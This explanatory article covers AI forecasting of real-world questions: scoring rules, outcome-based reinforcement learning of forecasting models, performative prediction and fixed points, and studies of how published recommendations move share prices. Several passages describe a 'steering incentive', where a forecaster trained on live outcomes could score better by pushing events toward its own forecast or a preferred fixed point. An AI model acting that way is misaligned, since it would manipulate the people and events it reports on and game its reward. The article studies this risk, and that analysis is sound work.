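# Which real-world forecasting questions a published AI forecast could influence

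## Forecasting questions, published forecasts and training on outcomes

A forecasting question is about a future event, with a fixed date and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability, which is scored after the date has passed. Websites such as Metaculus run tournaments on these questions, and people bet on them in prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Until a few years ago, nearly all forecasters were people. By 2026, AI systems answered the same questions about as well as skilled humans, some developers trained their systems on the outcomes of past questions, and investment funds, companies and governments were buying the forecasts. Some of those buyers can also affect the events being forecast. For example, a fund that reads an oil price forecast can affect the price by trading oil. Other events, such as earthquakes, are beyond any reader's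 influence.

The stated rule matters because people can otherwise argue about the answer indefinitely. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), a call for entries on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a poor question for this reason. Its example of a good question is whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record, which anybody can look up.

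### One question from wording to resolution

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened the question *Who will win the 2026 presidential election in Colombia?* (2025) on 21 November 2025. Its closing time was 07:01 UTC on 21 June 2026, about two in the morning in Bogotá on the day of the run-off, so nobody could enter a forecast once the count had begun. Under the rules, if a listed candidate left the race, the lawful replacement would replace them in the list of answers.

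A question also needs a resolution source, meaning the record, publication or person that settles the answer. For the same election, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Who will win the 2026 Colombian presidential election?* relied on the official results of the Registraduría Nacional del Estado Civil, Colombia's electoral authority. Its background notes gave forecasters an early December poll in which Iván Cepeda led with 31.9% and Abelardo de la Espriella, a criminal defence lawyer running on the far right, had 18.2%. De la Espriella won the run-off, and the resolution source matched the event, as it usually does. Two days after the vote, the EU Election Observation Mission reported in its *Colombia Presidential Run-off Preliminary Statement* (2026) that election officials had worked professionally and upheld the integrity of the electoral administration.

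Suppose a forecaster had put de la Espriella's chance of winning at 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. He won, so the forecaster's score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If he had lost, it would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The table adds two real forecasts of the same event, both approximate. Mantic, a London start-up that adapts other laboratories' AI models to forecasting, gave de la Espriella about 40% early in a Metaculus tournament, against a consensus of roughly 30%, according to its chief executive Toby Shevlane in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

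| Forecast that he wins | Brier score if he wins | Brier score if he loses | Log score if he wins | Log score if he loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (invented) | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.4 (Mantic) | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 0.3 (consensus) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Mantic did better than the consensus here, but one election is very little evidence of skill. If a few per cent of Colombians had voted differently, the ranking would have flipped.

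Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead worsens it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

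In the calculations above, the chance stays at 70% whatever the forecaster reports. But if people read the report and act on it, the chance may change, and the forecaster may then gain by changing it (the steering incentive).

### Training a model on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the better attempts more likely. The program scores a mathematics problem by checking the answer, and it can score a forecast by comparing it with what happened, without anyone grading the reasoning.

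In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, in this way on 5,120 questions, using the log score as the reward. For each question, the model was given only news from before a cutoff date and produced four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A second, frozen model determined whether the event had occurred, with access to later news but not to the forecasts. Each attempt's score was then compared with the average of the four. If the attempts on de la Espriella had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, their log scores after his win would be −1.61, −0.92, −0.69 and −0.36, with a mean of −0.89. Training would strengthen the reasoning behind the 0.7 (0.54 above the mean), weaken the reasoning behind the 0.2 (0.72 below it) and barely change the reasoning behind the 0.4. This may reward a lucky guess on any single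 question, and luck tends to average out only over thousands of questions. On 293 Metaculus questions kept out of training, the model's average Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179.

An earlier paper from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, used the Brier score instead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, giving it headlines from before a random date between each question's opening and scheduled close. After training on these plus 100,000 machine-written questions, and with seven runs combined, the model scored 0.190 on a fresh set of questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices, set by bettors, were still much more accurate, at 0.151.

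Both projects used training on resolved questions, meaning questions about events that were settled before the model made its forecast. The 2025 paper calls its method "online" only because the model was trained on each question once, in date order; the final outcomes were already in the dataset when training began. Mantic's method, as Shevlane described it to Reuters, also involves testing the system on historical data, grading it and then improving it.

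When a model is trained in 2026 to forecast a 2024 election, its forecasts cannot affect the votes because they have already been cast, although forecasts that other people published in 2024 may have affected them. During such training, the model can therefore improve its score only by describing the world better.

Live training uses forecasts that were published before the event and scored after it. A company might publish a forecast on Monday, see the event settled on Friday and use the score to adjust the model. If readers acted on the forecast, it partly determined the outcome, and therefore the reward. Live training differs from training on resolved questions because the forecast reached readers before the event, so a company that stores its published forecasts for a year before training on them is still doing live training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe feedback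 from deployed models as "under active exploration" but do not evaluate it.

### Who reads AI forecasts in 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides it through research. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in July 2026, Alexander used a system from the start-up FutureSearch to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost US$8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) estimated 5 to 10%.

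In the result that drew the most attention, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, had built it in under 150 hours. Mantic's AI system came second and another came fifth in a field of hundreds, Hindustan Times reported. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The win does not prove that AI systems now forecast better than people, because the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and its questions run for four months at most.

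Harder comparisons suggest that AI systems and top human forecasters are nearly tied. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to rule out chance, though they also took the top four individual places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with the caveat that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and was extrapolating from them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers at the institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

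A forecast's effect depends at least as much on who reads it as on how accurate it is. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told AFP that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, The Straits Times). Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for the regulation of its industry and has worked for the British government. Asked about financial markets, Mantic's Shevlane said of AI forecasting, "I think it's probably already having a small impact", because customers use Mantic's forecasts when they make trading decisions. This is a guess from someone who sells the product, and he offered no measurement, but it is plausible because a fund that trades on a forecast moves the price at least slightly. It is not evidence that an AI forecast has yet changed an election or a policy.

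Much of this reading happens in private. The start-ups' products will stay with professional clients for some time because individuals cannot afford them, according to La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises*, a longer version of the AFP report. A private forecast can still undermine its own accuracy. Here, a forecast counts as published if people who can affect the outcome can read it before the outcome is settled. A confidential report to a single fund therefore counts if the fund's trades can move the price being forecast.

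Other AI forecasts are public. Metaculus plans to post its own on every question in the 2027 contest, and its Autocast tool lets users ask a model almost any question, as Hanania described in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* after trying it with the firm's director of product. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, published probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with their reasoning, in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that Mantic and FutureSearch each predicted that its experts would rate American democracy at 56 out of 100 at the end of the year, while human forecasters on Metaculus expected 51. Those experts are among the people most likely to read the forecasts, which could therefore influence their ratings, though it is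 unknown whether they will.

### Influence on the outcome, and what resembles it

People studied how predictions can change what they predict long before AI. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. Computer scientists now study the wider phenomenon as performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey it in *Performative Prediction*. It also covers self-defeating forecasts, such as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to it and fill it up. Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, but economists in the 1950s showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for a forecast's effect so that it still comes true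 (a fixed point). These effects matter for machine learning because a model can reach a low error either by learning the world as it is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict.

Testing whether a forecast influenced an event would mean comparing the event's probability if the forecast is published with its probability if the same forecast is withheld. Several other things look like influence but involve no difference between these two probabilities.

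A model may appear to foresee an event because the answer leaked into its reading, for example when a news archive put the wrong date on an article. In that case, the event has influenced the forecast rather than the other way round. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used another AI model to find questions whose headlines contained facts that nobody could have known at the time, and removed them from their test set. To prevent a subtler leak, they kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. A question such as "Will this happen before December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so including questions that resolved early would give the set too many yeses.

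Some forecasters also bet on outcomes. FutureSearch trades on its own forecasts, and by September its US$100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers had turned US$35 into US$1.94 million there in seven months. A financial stake gives a forecaster a motive to interfere with an event or publish something misleading, so readers have good reason to want to know about it. But whether a forecaster has a stake is a separate question from whether the published forecast affects the outcome. A bettor can change an outcome by bribing an official without publishing anything, and a forecaster with no stake may change one through its readers.

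Someone may also alter the resolution source. If a clerk at the Registraduría had posted a false tally, the question about Colombia could have resolved to the wrong name even though no votes had changed. A forecast might even have tempted the clerk to do this, and it would then have changed how the question resolved without affecting the election.

An effect on the outcome is probably most often confused with an effect on betting odds. Suppose a trader reads Mantic's 40% forecast, finds contracts on de la Espriella at 30 cents and buys until they cost 35. The forecast has raised the market's estimate by five percentage points but hasn't changed any votes. The change in odds affects the election only if voters, donors or campaigners see it and respond. If the question is about the contract's price, however, the trader's purchases directly affect the outcome.

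## What makes a question exposed to a forecast

Let q be an event's probability if a forecaster keeps a forecast private, and f(p) its probability if people can read a forecast of p. The question's exposure to that forecast is f(p) − q. The notation for f, called the response function, follows *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a company has a 60% chance of launching a product by June if the forecast stays private, and a 63% chance if a popular site publishes a forecast of 90%. Then q is 0.6, f(0.9) is 0.63, and the exposure is three percentage points.

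The influence slope, α, is the gradient of f. If raising the forecast by ten points to 80% raises the chance of a launch by one point to 62%, α is 0.1. A forecast is self-fulfilling if α is positive and self-defeating if α is negative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how some American school districts predict each pupil's likelihood of graduating and give extra help to those with poor prospects. A low forecast there raises the pupil's chances, so α is negative. If α is zero, the forecaster can't change the outcome by choosing a different number, but publishing any number may still matter. A forecast about an obscure bank, for example, might make its depositors nervous whatever the percentage.

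A correlation between forecasts and outcomes is not evidence of exposure, which is a causal effect. Good forecasters give high probabilities to events that are going to happen anyway. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the effect of a forecast as the expected outcome if somebody sets the forecast to a given value while everything known about the case stays the same. They prove that past records are in general not enough to identify this effect if the forecaster always turns the same information into the same number, because the records then contain no cases with the same information but different forecasts. Some randomness in the forecasts solves this problem by creating such cases.

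### Estimating the slope

A presidential election or a product launch happens only once, so nobody can observe f directly. A rough estimate of the slope multiplies four quantities:

α ≈ reach × uptake × outcome elasticity × the share of the response that lead time allows

Reach is the share of the people able to affect the outcome who see the forecast. Uptake is how far a reader's belief moves for each point of the forecast. Outcome elasticity is how far the event's probability moves for each point of change in the beliefs of all the people able to affect it. Lead time is the time from publication until the outcome is settled, and it may cut the response short. The formula is this reference's own working approximation, not an established result. All the numbers in the table are invented.

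| Event | Reach | Uptake | Outcome elasticity | Share allowed by lead time | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate wins a large election | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A company launches a product, and the executive who decides reads the odds | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.108 |
| An eclipse occurs | any | any | 0 | any | 0 |

With one decision-maker, reach is the chance that this person sees the forecast. The elasticity of 0.4 means that if the executive becomes ten points more confident of a launch, the probability of a launch rises by four points, perhaps because she books the advertising. Raising the published forecast by ten points then raises the chance of a launch by about 1.1 points. In the election, the same increase adds 0.01 points. The election's elasticity is the hardest of these numbers to guess, but even if it were ten times larger, the election's slope would be only about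 a tenth of the executive's. The eclipse's slope would be zero even if everyone read and believed the forecast.

Multiplying averages in this way can understate α when the people who read forecasts are also the people with the most influence. For example, a forecast that reaches a tenth of voters may reach nearly every large donor and campaign manager. The calculation also treats the response as linear, so the tenth point of change in the forecast has the same effect as the first.

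### Lead time

A short lead time usually reduces exposure because people need time to act. If the executive needs three weeks to bring a launch forward, a forecast published three days before the deadline can hardly help. Someone who read one of the last forecasts of the Colombian run-off on the morning of polling day could still have decided whether to vote, but it was too late to raise money or make an advertisement.

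The other quantities, however, can be larger when a forecast is published later. By the time most people decide what to do, newer polls and forecasts have replaced a forecast published a year ahead, but not one published that morning. The outcome may also be finely balanced by then, which raises its elasticity.

Suppose a forecast shifts the expected margin between two candidates by 0.1 percentage points. Six months before the vote, the candidates are level, and the error in predicting the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four points. The shift then changes a candidate's chance of winning by about one percentage point. If they are still level on the eve of the vote and the standard deviation has fallen to one point, the same shift changes that chance by about four points. If one candidate instead leads by three points on the eve, it changes the chance by only about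 0.04 points. As the vote approaches, close contests become more sensitive to such a shift, while lopsided ones become much less sensitive.

Most large elections are probably in the insensitive group for most of the campaign. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, note that information available months in advance predicts the popular vote for president to within a few percentage points, so the campaign seems to matter only in very close races. A published probability will rarely change the winner if a whole campaign rarely does.

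Forecasts of short-horizon events can also be scored sooner, which has no effect on α but matters for live training. A developer can publish, score and learn from a series of one-week questions up to 52 times a year, but from a one-year question only once. Training is therefore more likely to pick up a small but regular influence on the weekly outcomes.

### What a forecast adds to public odds

Withholding one forecast leaves all the other polls, prices and forecasts in place, so the baseline q already includes their effects. The test is therefore whether people who can affect the event would believe anything different without this particular forecast. If a contract on the product launch trades at 60 cents and an AI system publishes 61%, an executive who has seen the price learns almost nothing from the forecast. In *Stacking the Deck*, a 1984 Harvard Crimson article on the effects of polls,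 a commentator similarly argued that polls don't deserve the blame for bandwagons because voters also learn who is ahead from the media, neighbours, leaflets and door-to-door campaigning.

A forecast that repeats the odds can still influence people who never look at betting markets or don't trust them. Low exposure for one forecast does not imply a low slope, because a different forecast could have had more influence. If the executive trusts the AI system, a forecast of 90% would have influenced her even though 61% did not.

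A forecast influences readers less when they also see other forecasts. If a reader gives ten forecasts equal weight, a one-point change in one of them moves the reader's estimate by a tenth of a point. But if all ten come from the same AI model, an error or bias that shifts the model's forecast by one point shifts all ten, and the reader's estimate moves by the full point. Counting the sites that publish forecasts can therefore mislead people about how much any one forecaster matters.

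### Drift and reversion

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers two simple shapes for the response function. In the drift model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q

Here the influence slope is α everywhere. With the executive's invented slope of 0.108 and a 60% chance of a launch without the forecast, publishing 90% raises the chance to 63.2%, while publishing 60% leaves it unchanged. In Chan's example, people who read a forecast of high inflation buy goods before their cash loses value, and the extra demand pushes prices up.

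The reversion model is for events that become less predictable when a forecaster is very confident. A forecast of near-certain victory, for instance, might lead a candidate's supporters to stay at home. The formula is

f(p) = 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)q, where ψ = 4(p − 0.5)²

The weight ψ is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a candidate would have a 70% chance of winning without any forecast, publishing 50% leaves that chance unchanged, publishing 90% reduces it to about 57%, and publishing 100% reduces it to 50%. A large election is unlikely to respond this strongly. Oddly, the formula also gives a forecast of 10% exactly the same effect on the candidate's chance as a forecast of 90%. It is useful mainly for showing that α can depend on p. In this example the slope is zero at a forecast of 50% and −0.64 at 90%, so an estimate from cautious forecasts would be badly wrong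 for confident ones.

### Forecasts that remain true after publication

If a forecaster corrects for people's reaction to a forecast, people may react to the corrected forecast too, and so on. Herbert Simon argued that this was not a "vicious circle" in a 1954 paper on election forecasts, quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave a more general argument in *The Predictability of Social Events*, using the market for a typical commodity.

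An invented potato market illustrates their argument. Suppose the price at harvest is 150 minus half the price that farmers expected when they planted, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Without a published forecast, they expect 80, and the price is 110. If an economist predicts 110 and tells nobody, her private prediction is correct. But if she publishes 110 and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the price is 95. If she publishes 95, the price is 102.5. If she publishes 100, the price is 100, so 100 is the fixed point.

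The economist can find the answer in one step by solving P = 150 − P/2, instead of revising her forecast each time the farmers respond to it. Repeated revisions don't always settle down. If the price were 300 minus twice the expected price, publishing 110 would lead to a price of 80, publishing 80 would lead to 140, and the errors would keep growing, even though a forecast of 100 would come true.

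If f has no jumps, it has a fixed point, a probability p at which f(p) = p. On a graph of f(p) against p, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts over several outcomes.

Simon also found that an election always has at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true after it is published, that leaves the winner unchanged. There may be other fixed points where publishing the forecast changes the winner. A pollster who published one of these would look accurate even though the forecast had decided the election.

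The requirement that the curve has no jumps attracted most of the criticism. The cosmologist John D. Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. His objection matters little in practice for a large electorate, because although each person either votes or doesn't, millions of people with different tipping points produce a nearly smooth response. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a 1982 article in the philosophy journal Inquiry, argued that Simon's proof depended more on its assumptions about society than on the mathematics.

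It has much more force when one person decides. Suppose a minister has an 80% chance of introducing a tax, unless the published forecast puts the chance above 50%. Above that level she fears a run on some asset, and the chance falls to 20%. No published forecast can then be right, because any number above 50% makes the true chance 20% and any other number leaves it at 80%.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 50% or 51%, the minister introduces the tax half the time, which almost matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn forecasts of this kind from observed outcomes, however abruptly people respond to the forecasts. Its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.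 The algorithm needs many similar decisions to learn from, so it is of little help with a single tax. It may also produce forecasts that are correct on average but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Even where a fixed point exists, finding it takes a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. In the potato market, if farmers move only halfway from their own expectation of 80 towards the economist's figure, the forecast that comes true is 104 instead of 100. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that a forecaster who knows exactly how a policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction, but if the forecaster is uncertain about it, the best forecast is biased. Jordan (1980),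 in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### The bank run

An event can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. They give the probability of a run as

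f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% matches the resulting probability of a run. The bank's loans and reserves are the same in each case. A reader who saw only that runs followed nine out of ten of the newspaper's 90% forecasts would conclude that the newspaper was very good at judging banks.

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, works out the resulting probability, publishes that as its new forecast, and keeps repeating this. A forecast of 50% results in a probability of 47.6%, and the sequence gradually falls to 10%. A forecast of 70% results in 71.8%, and the sequence climbs to 90%. The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%, because near that point a small change in the forecast changes the probability by about 1.2 times as much. Near 10% and 90%, it changes the probability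 by only 0.4 and 0.64 times as much. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about training AI forecasters to settle on a fixed point without choosing which one, likewise concludes that the starting point and the search procedure determine which one they reach.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Banach's, there is only one fixed point if the response function's slope always stays between -1 and 1. The slopes guessed above for an election and an executive are far below 1, so several fixed points are likely only where people care a great deal about what others will do, as depositors do. Palacio-Vera calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road, "hermits". Among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast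 was possible.

So accuracy is poor evidence that a forecaster has no influence. Perdomo makes the same point about calibrated forecasts in general. Someone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes may see only a good forecaster, even when the forecasts partly caused the outcomes. When there are several fixed points, a forecaster may also score better at one than at another, which gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the outcome with the better score.

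### When behaviour changes but the answer does not

Forecasts often change what people do without changing the event being forecast. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a New York Times article's example of someone who reads that there is a 20% chance of rain and leaves the umbrella at home. That decision doesn't affect the chance of rain. An eclipse forecast may fill every hotel along the path of the shadow. A question about hotel prices in one of those towns may therefore be highly exposed to the forecast, while a question about whether the eclipse will occur has no exposure.

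The same applies to events that people do control. If a forecast of a close election brings out 10,000 extra voters who split evenly between the candidates, a question about turnout is much more exposed than one about the winner, which is hardly exposed at all. If the executive reads a confident forecast and moves her launch from 20 May to 2 May, a question about whether the product will launch by June still resolves to yes, but one with a deadline of 10 May now resolves to yes instead of no. Exposure depends on the wording and the deadline as well as the subject, so two questions about the same launch can need different ratings.

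## Asset prices and other market prices

Readers of a forecast can change a market price more directly than almost any other outcome, because their trades help set it. A fund that believes a forecast can trade US$50 million on it, whereas a voter has only one vote. In a very large market, though, even that much may barely move the price, and any change may vanish within days. The exposure of a question about a price therefore depends on how far readers' trades move the price and how much of that change remains when the question resolves.

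### Information and buying pressure

Suppose a share rises from $100 to $104 overnight after a well-known analyst recommends it. The analyst may have noticed that the company's new factory was ahead of schedule, which other investors had missed, and the company may really be worth 4% more. Or the analyst's followers may have all bought at once and pushed the price above what the company is worth.

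The price over the following weeks helps show which explanation is right. If the analyst had good information, there is no particular reason for the price to fall back, and it may keep rising if other investors are slow to catch on. If the rise came from a rush of buyers, the price should drop towards $100 once the rush ends and other investors sell at the inflated price. A drop to $101 would suggest that roughly three dollars of the rise came from buying pressure and one from information. Economists usually run this test on the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return on similar shares over the same days, so that a rise in the whole market doesn't count.

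A single share's price is too noisy to reveal a 3% reversal after a recommendation. If the price typically moves by 2% a day, it will typically move by about 14% over 50 trading days for reasons that have nothing to do with the recommendation. Averaging over 300 unrelated shares reduces that noise to about 0.8%, which makes the reversal visible.

A recommendation can cause a lasting rise in a share's price and still have little effect on questions that resolve much later. If the company was going to announce the factory's progress six weeks later anyway, the share would have reached $104 by then without the recommendation. The recommendation could change the answer to a question about next week's price, but hardly the answer to one about the price in three months. Buying pressure also fades, though for a different reason, so in both cases the questions that resolve soon after publication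 are usually the most exposed.

### Analysts, darts and a television show

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, examined new buy and sell recommendations from analysts at major American brokerage firms. Prices reacted strongly and immediately, even though few recommendations coincided with fresh news or contained facts that investors could not already find. Prices then rose a further 2.4% on average over a short period after buy recommendations and fell a further 9.1% over six months after sell recommendations. Womack concluded that the analysts seemed to have skill. The lack of a reversal supports this conclusion, but buying or selling pressure could have taken more than six months to wear off.

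Most of the price reaction to an analyst's recommendation comes quickly. *The Information Content of Analysts' Recommendations Revisited*, a 2016 paper, divided the hours after each recommendation into 15-minute intervals. After an upgrade, the price reacted almost fully at the start and rose only another 0.18% over the next two and a half hours. After a downgrade, it fell another 0.44%. Trading costs would probably have cancelled the profit from trading on either move.

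Analysts' recommendations seem to attract more buying pressure when a newspaper publishes them. In *The "Dartboard" Column*, Barber and Loeffler (1993) studied shares that analysts picked for a monthly Wall Street Journal column between 1988 and 1990. Over the two days after publication, the average abnormal return was 4%, nearly twice what earlier research had found for analysts' recommendations, and trading volume doubled. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler attributed the rise to both naive buying and genuine information, as the partial reversal implies.

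The television show Mad Money allowed a cleaner test because its host, the former hedge fund manager Jim Cramer, recommended shares at 6 pm, after the New York Stock Exchange had closed. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2012), in *Market Madness?*, compared the last price before the show with the first price the next morning. In their 2009 working paper, the average abnormal return overnight was 3.38% for 331 shares that Cramer recommended for the first time between November 2005 and June 2006. It was 6.69% for the smallest companies and 0.67% for the largest.

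The price jumps seem to have come from Cramer's show rather than from earlier news about the companies he picked. After-hours trading records showed that prices jumped during the hour when the show was on air, with almost no rise beforehand. Other news about a company also made no detectable difference to the overnight jump once the researchers had allowed for the company's size and the riskiness and liquidity of its shares.

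Prices then partly reversed. The average gain was over 3% two days after the show and under 2% by the nineteenth trading day. Among companies with no other news, it fell from 3.8% to 1.1% over 50 days, a loss of about 70% of the original gain. Among companies with other news, it rose from 2.0% to 2.7%. Some traders evidently expected the reversal. The volume of short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) was about two-thirds higher on the day after a recommendation than on the day of the show. Short sellers didn't correct the inflated prices at once, partly because borrowing the shares became more expensive.

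Both the size and the wealth of the audience mattered. An increase of about 34,000 in the number of high-income households watching was associated with an extra 0.8 percentage points of overnight return, whereas the number of low-income households made no detectable difference. For a question about a price, a forecast's reach should therefore be measured by how much money its readers can invest rather than by how many readers it has. By that measure, a forecast that goes to five hedge funds may have more reach than one that goes to a million people with no savings.

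Cramer's sell recommendations had only weak effects, according to the 2012 version. This is probably because any viewer could buy the stock, but few already owned it or knew how to sell it short. If so, a pessimistic forecast aimed at ordinary investors will usually move a price less than an optimistic one.

The time of day at which a question resolves can also matter. *Overnight Returns and Firm-Specific Investor Sentiment* (2018) cites evidence that individuals tend to place orders outside working hours, for brokers to carry out when the market opens. After an event that attracts attention, these orders push up the opening price, and the price falls back during the day. A question about the opening price would therefore be more exposed to a forecast's influence than one about the closing price on the same date.

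These studies measure exposure but not the influence slope α, because a "buy" recommendation is not a probability and nobody varied how strongly Cramer or the analysts recommended a stock.

### Stock advice from AI systems

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in South Korea in which 400 employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance between eleven investment products. Each participant was then randomly shown either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. The two groups' final choices differed by about 37% as much as the two AI portfolios did. Four in five participants revised their allocation, and most of those moved about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect, although viewers of Mad Money responded more strongly to the picks that Cramer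 explained at length.

The 37% figure reflects both whether people accepted the advice and whether they acted on their new belief. It is high enough for AI advice to affect prices if many people receive the same advice, but it may not carry over to real trading. In the study, the money was hypothetical apart from a performance bonus, participants had to look at the advice, and they had no competing recommendations from sources such as the news or family.

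Many people seem to ask AI systems for help with stocks. According to an article from HEC Paris on 1.7 million stock-related queries to a Chinese AI platform, users often begin with broad questions, such as which stocks are worth watching, and later ask about particular companies. The broad questions are more likely to create buying pressure, because thousands of users who ask for suggestions may get the same few names.

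*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked for signs of this in American share prices. It compared 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages that overlapped with trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, trading volume among small investors fell by 5.6%. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in share prices accounted for 11.4% of price movement across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. This fits the idea that ChatGPT gives many investors similar opinions at once.

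The paper also applies the reversal test. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors was followed by further price falls within minutes and a recovery within three to five days, as selling pressure would predict. That pattern disappeared during outages. Heavy buying was followed by no similar sign of a reversal, and several of the estimates are only weakly significant. The data did not show what anyone had asked ChatGPT or link its answers to particular trades. The paper also cites other studies in which AI tools made small investors' trades better informed, so the overall effect may be a mixture of information and pressure, as it was with the Dartboard column.

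AI advice that only rearranges public information should produce mostly price pressure. Pan, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, collected 2,845 forecasts that Google's Gemini Deep Research made about large American shares between May and October 2025, before the outcomes were known. They concluded that the content publicly available on the internet, rather than the model's ability, limited the quality of its research. Newer systems may be better at finding what other investors have missed, which is what a fund pays a specialist forecaster to do. None of these studies measures how a single AI forecast affected a price, as Engelberg and colleagues did for Cramer's recommendations.

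### The FiveThirtyEight error of 2018

On the night of the American midterm elections in November 2018, a faulty forecast nearly provided a natural experiment. FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its statistical election forecasts, was updating its probabilities as votes came in. At about 8:15 pm, its model suddenly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which the Democrats went on to win. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that partial vote counts had biased the model's estimates. FiveThirtyEight soon changed the model to wait for projections of the results instead.

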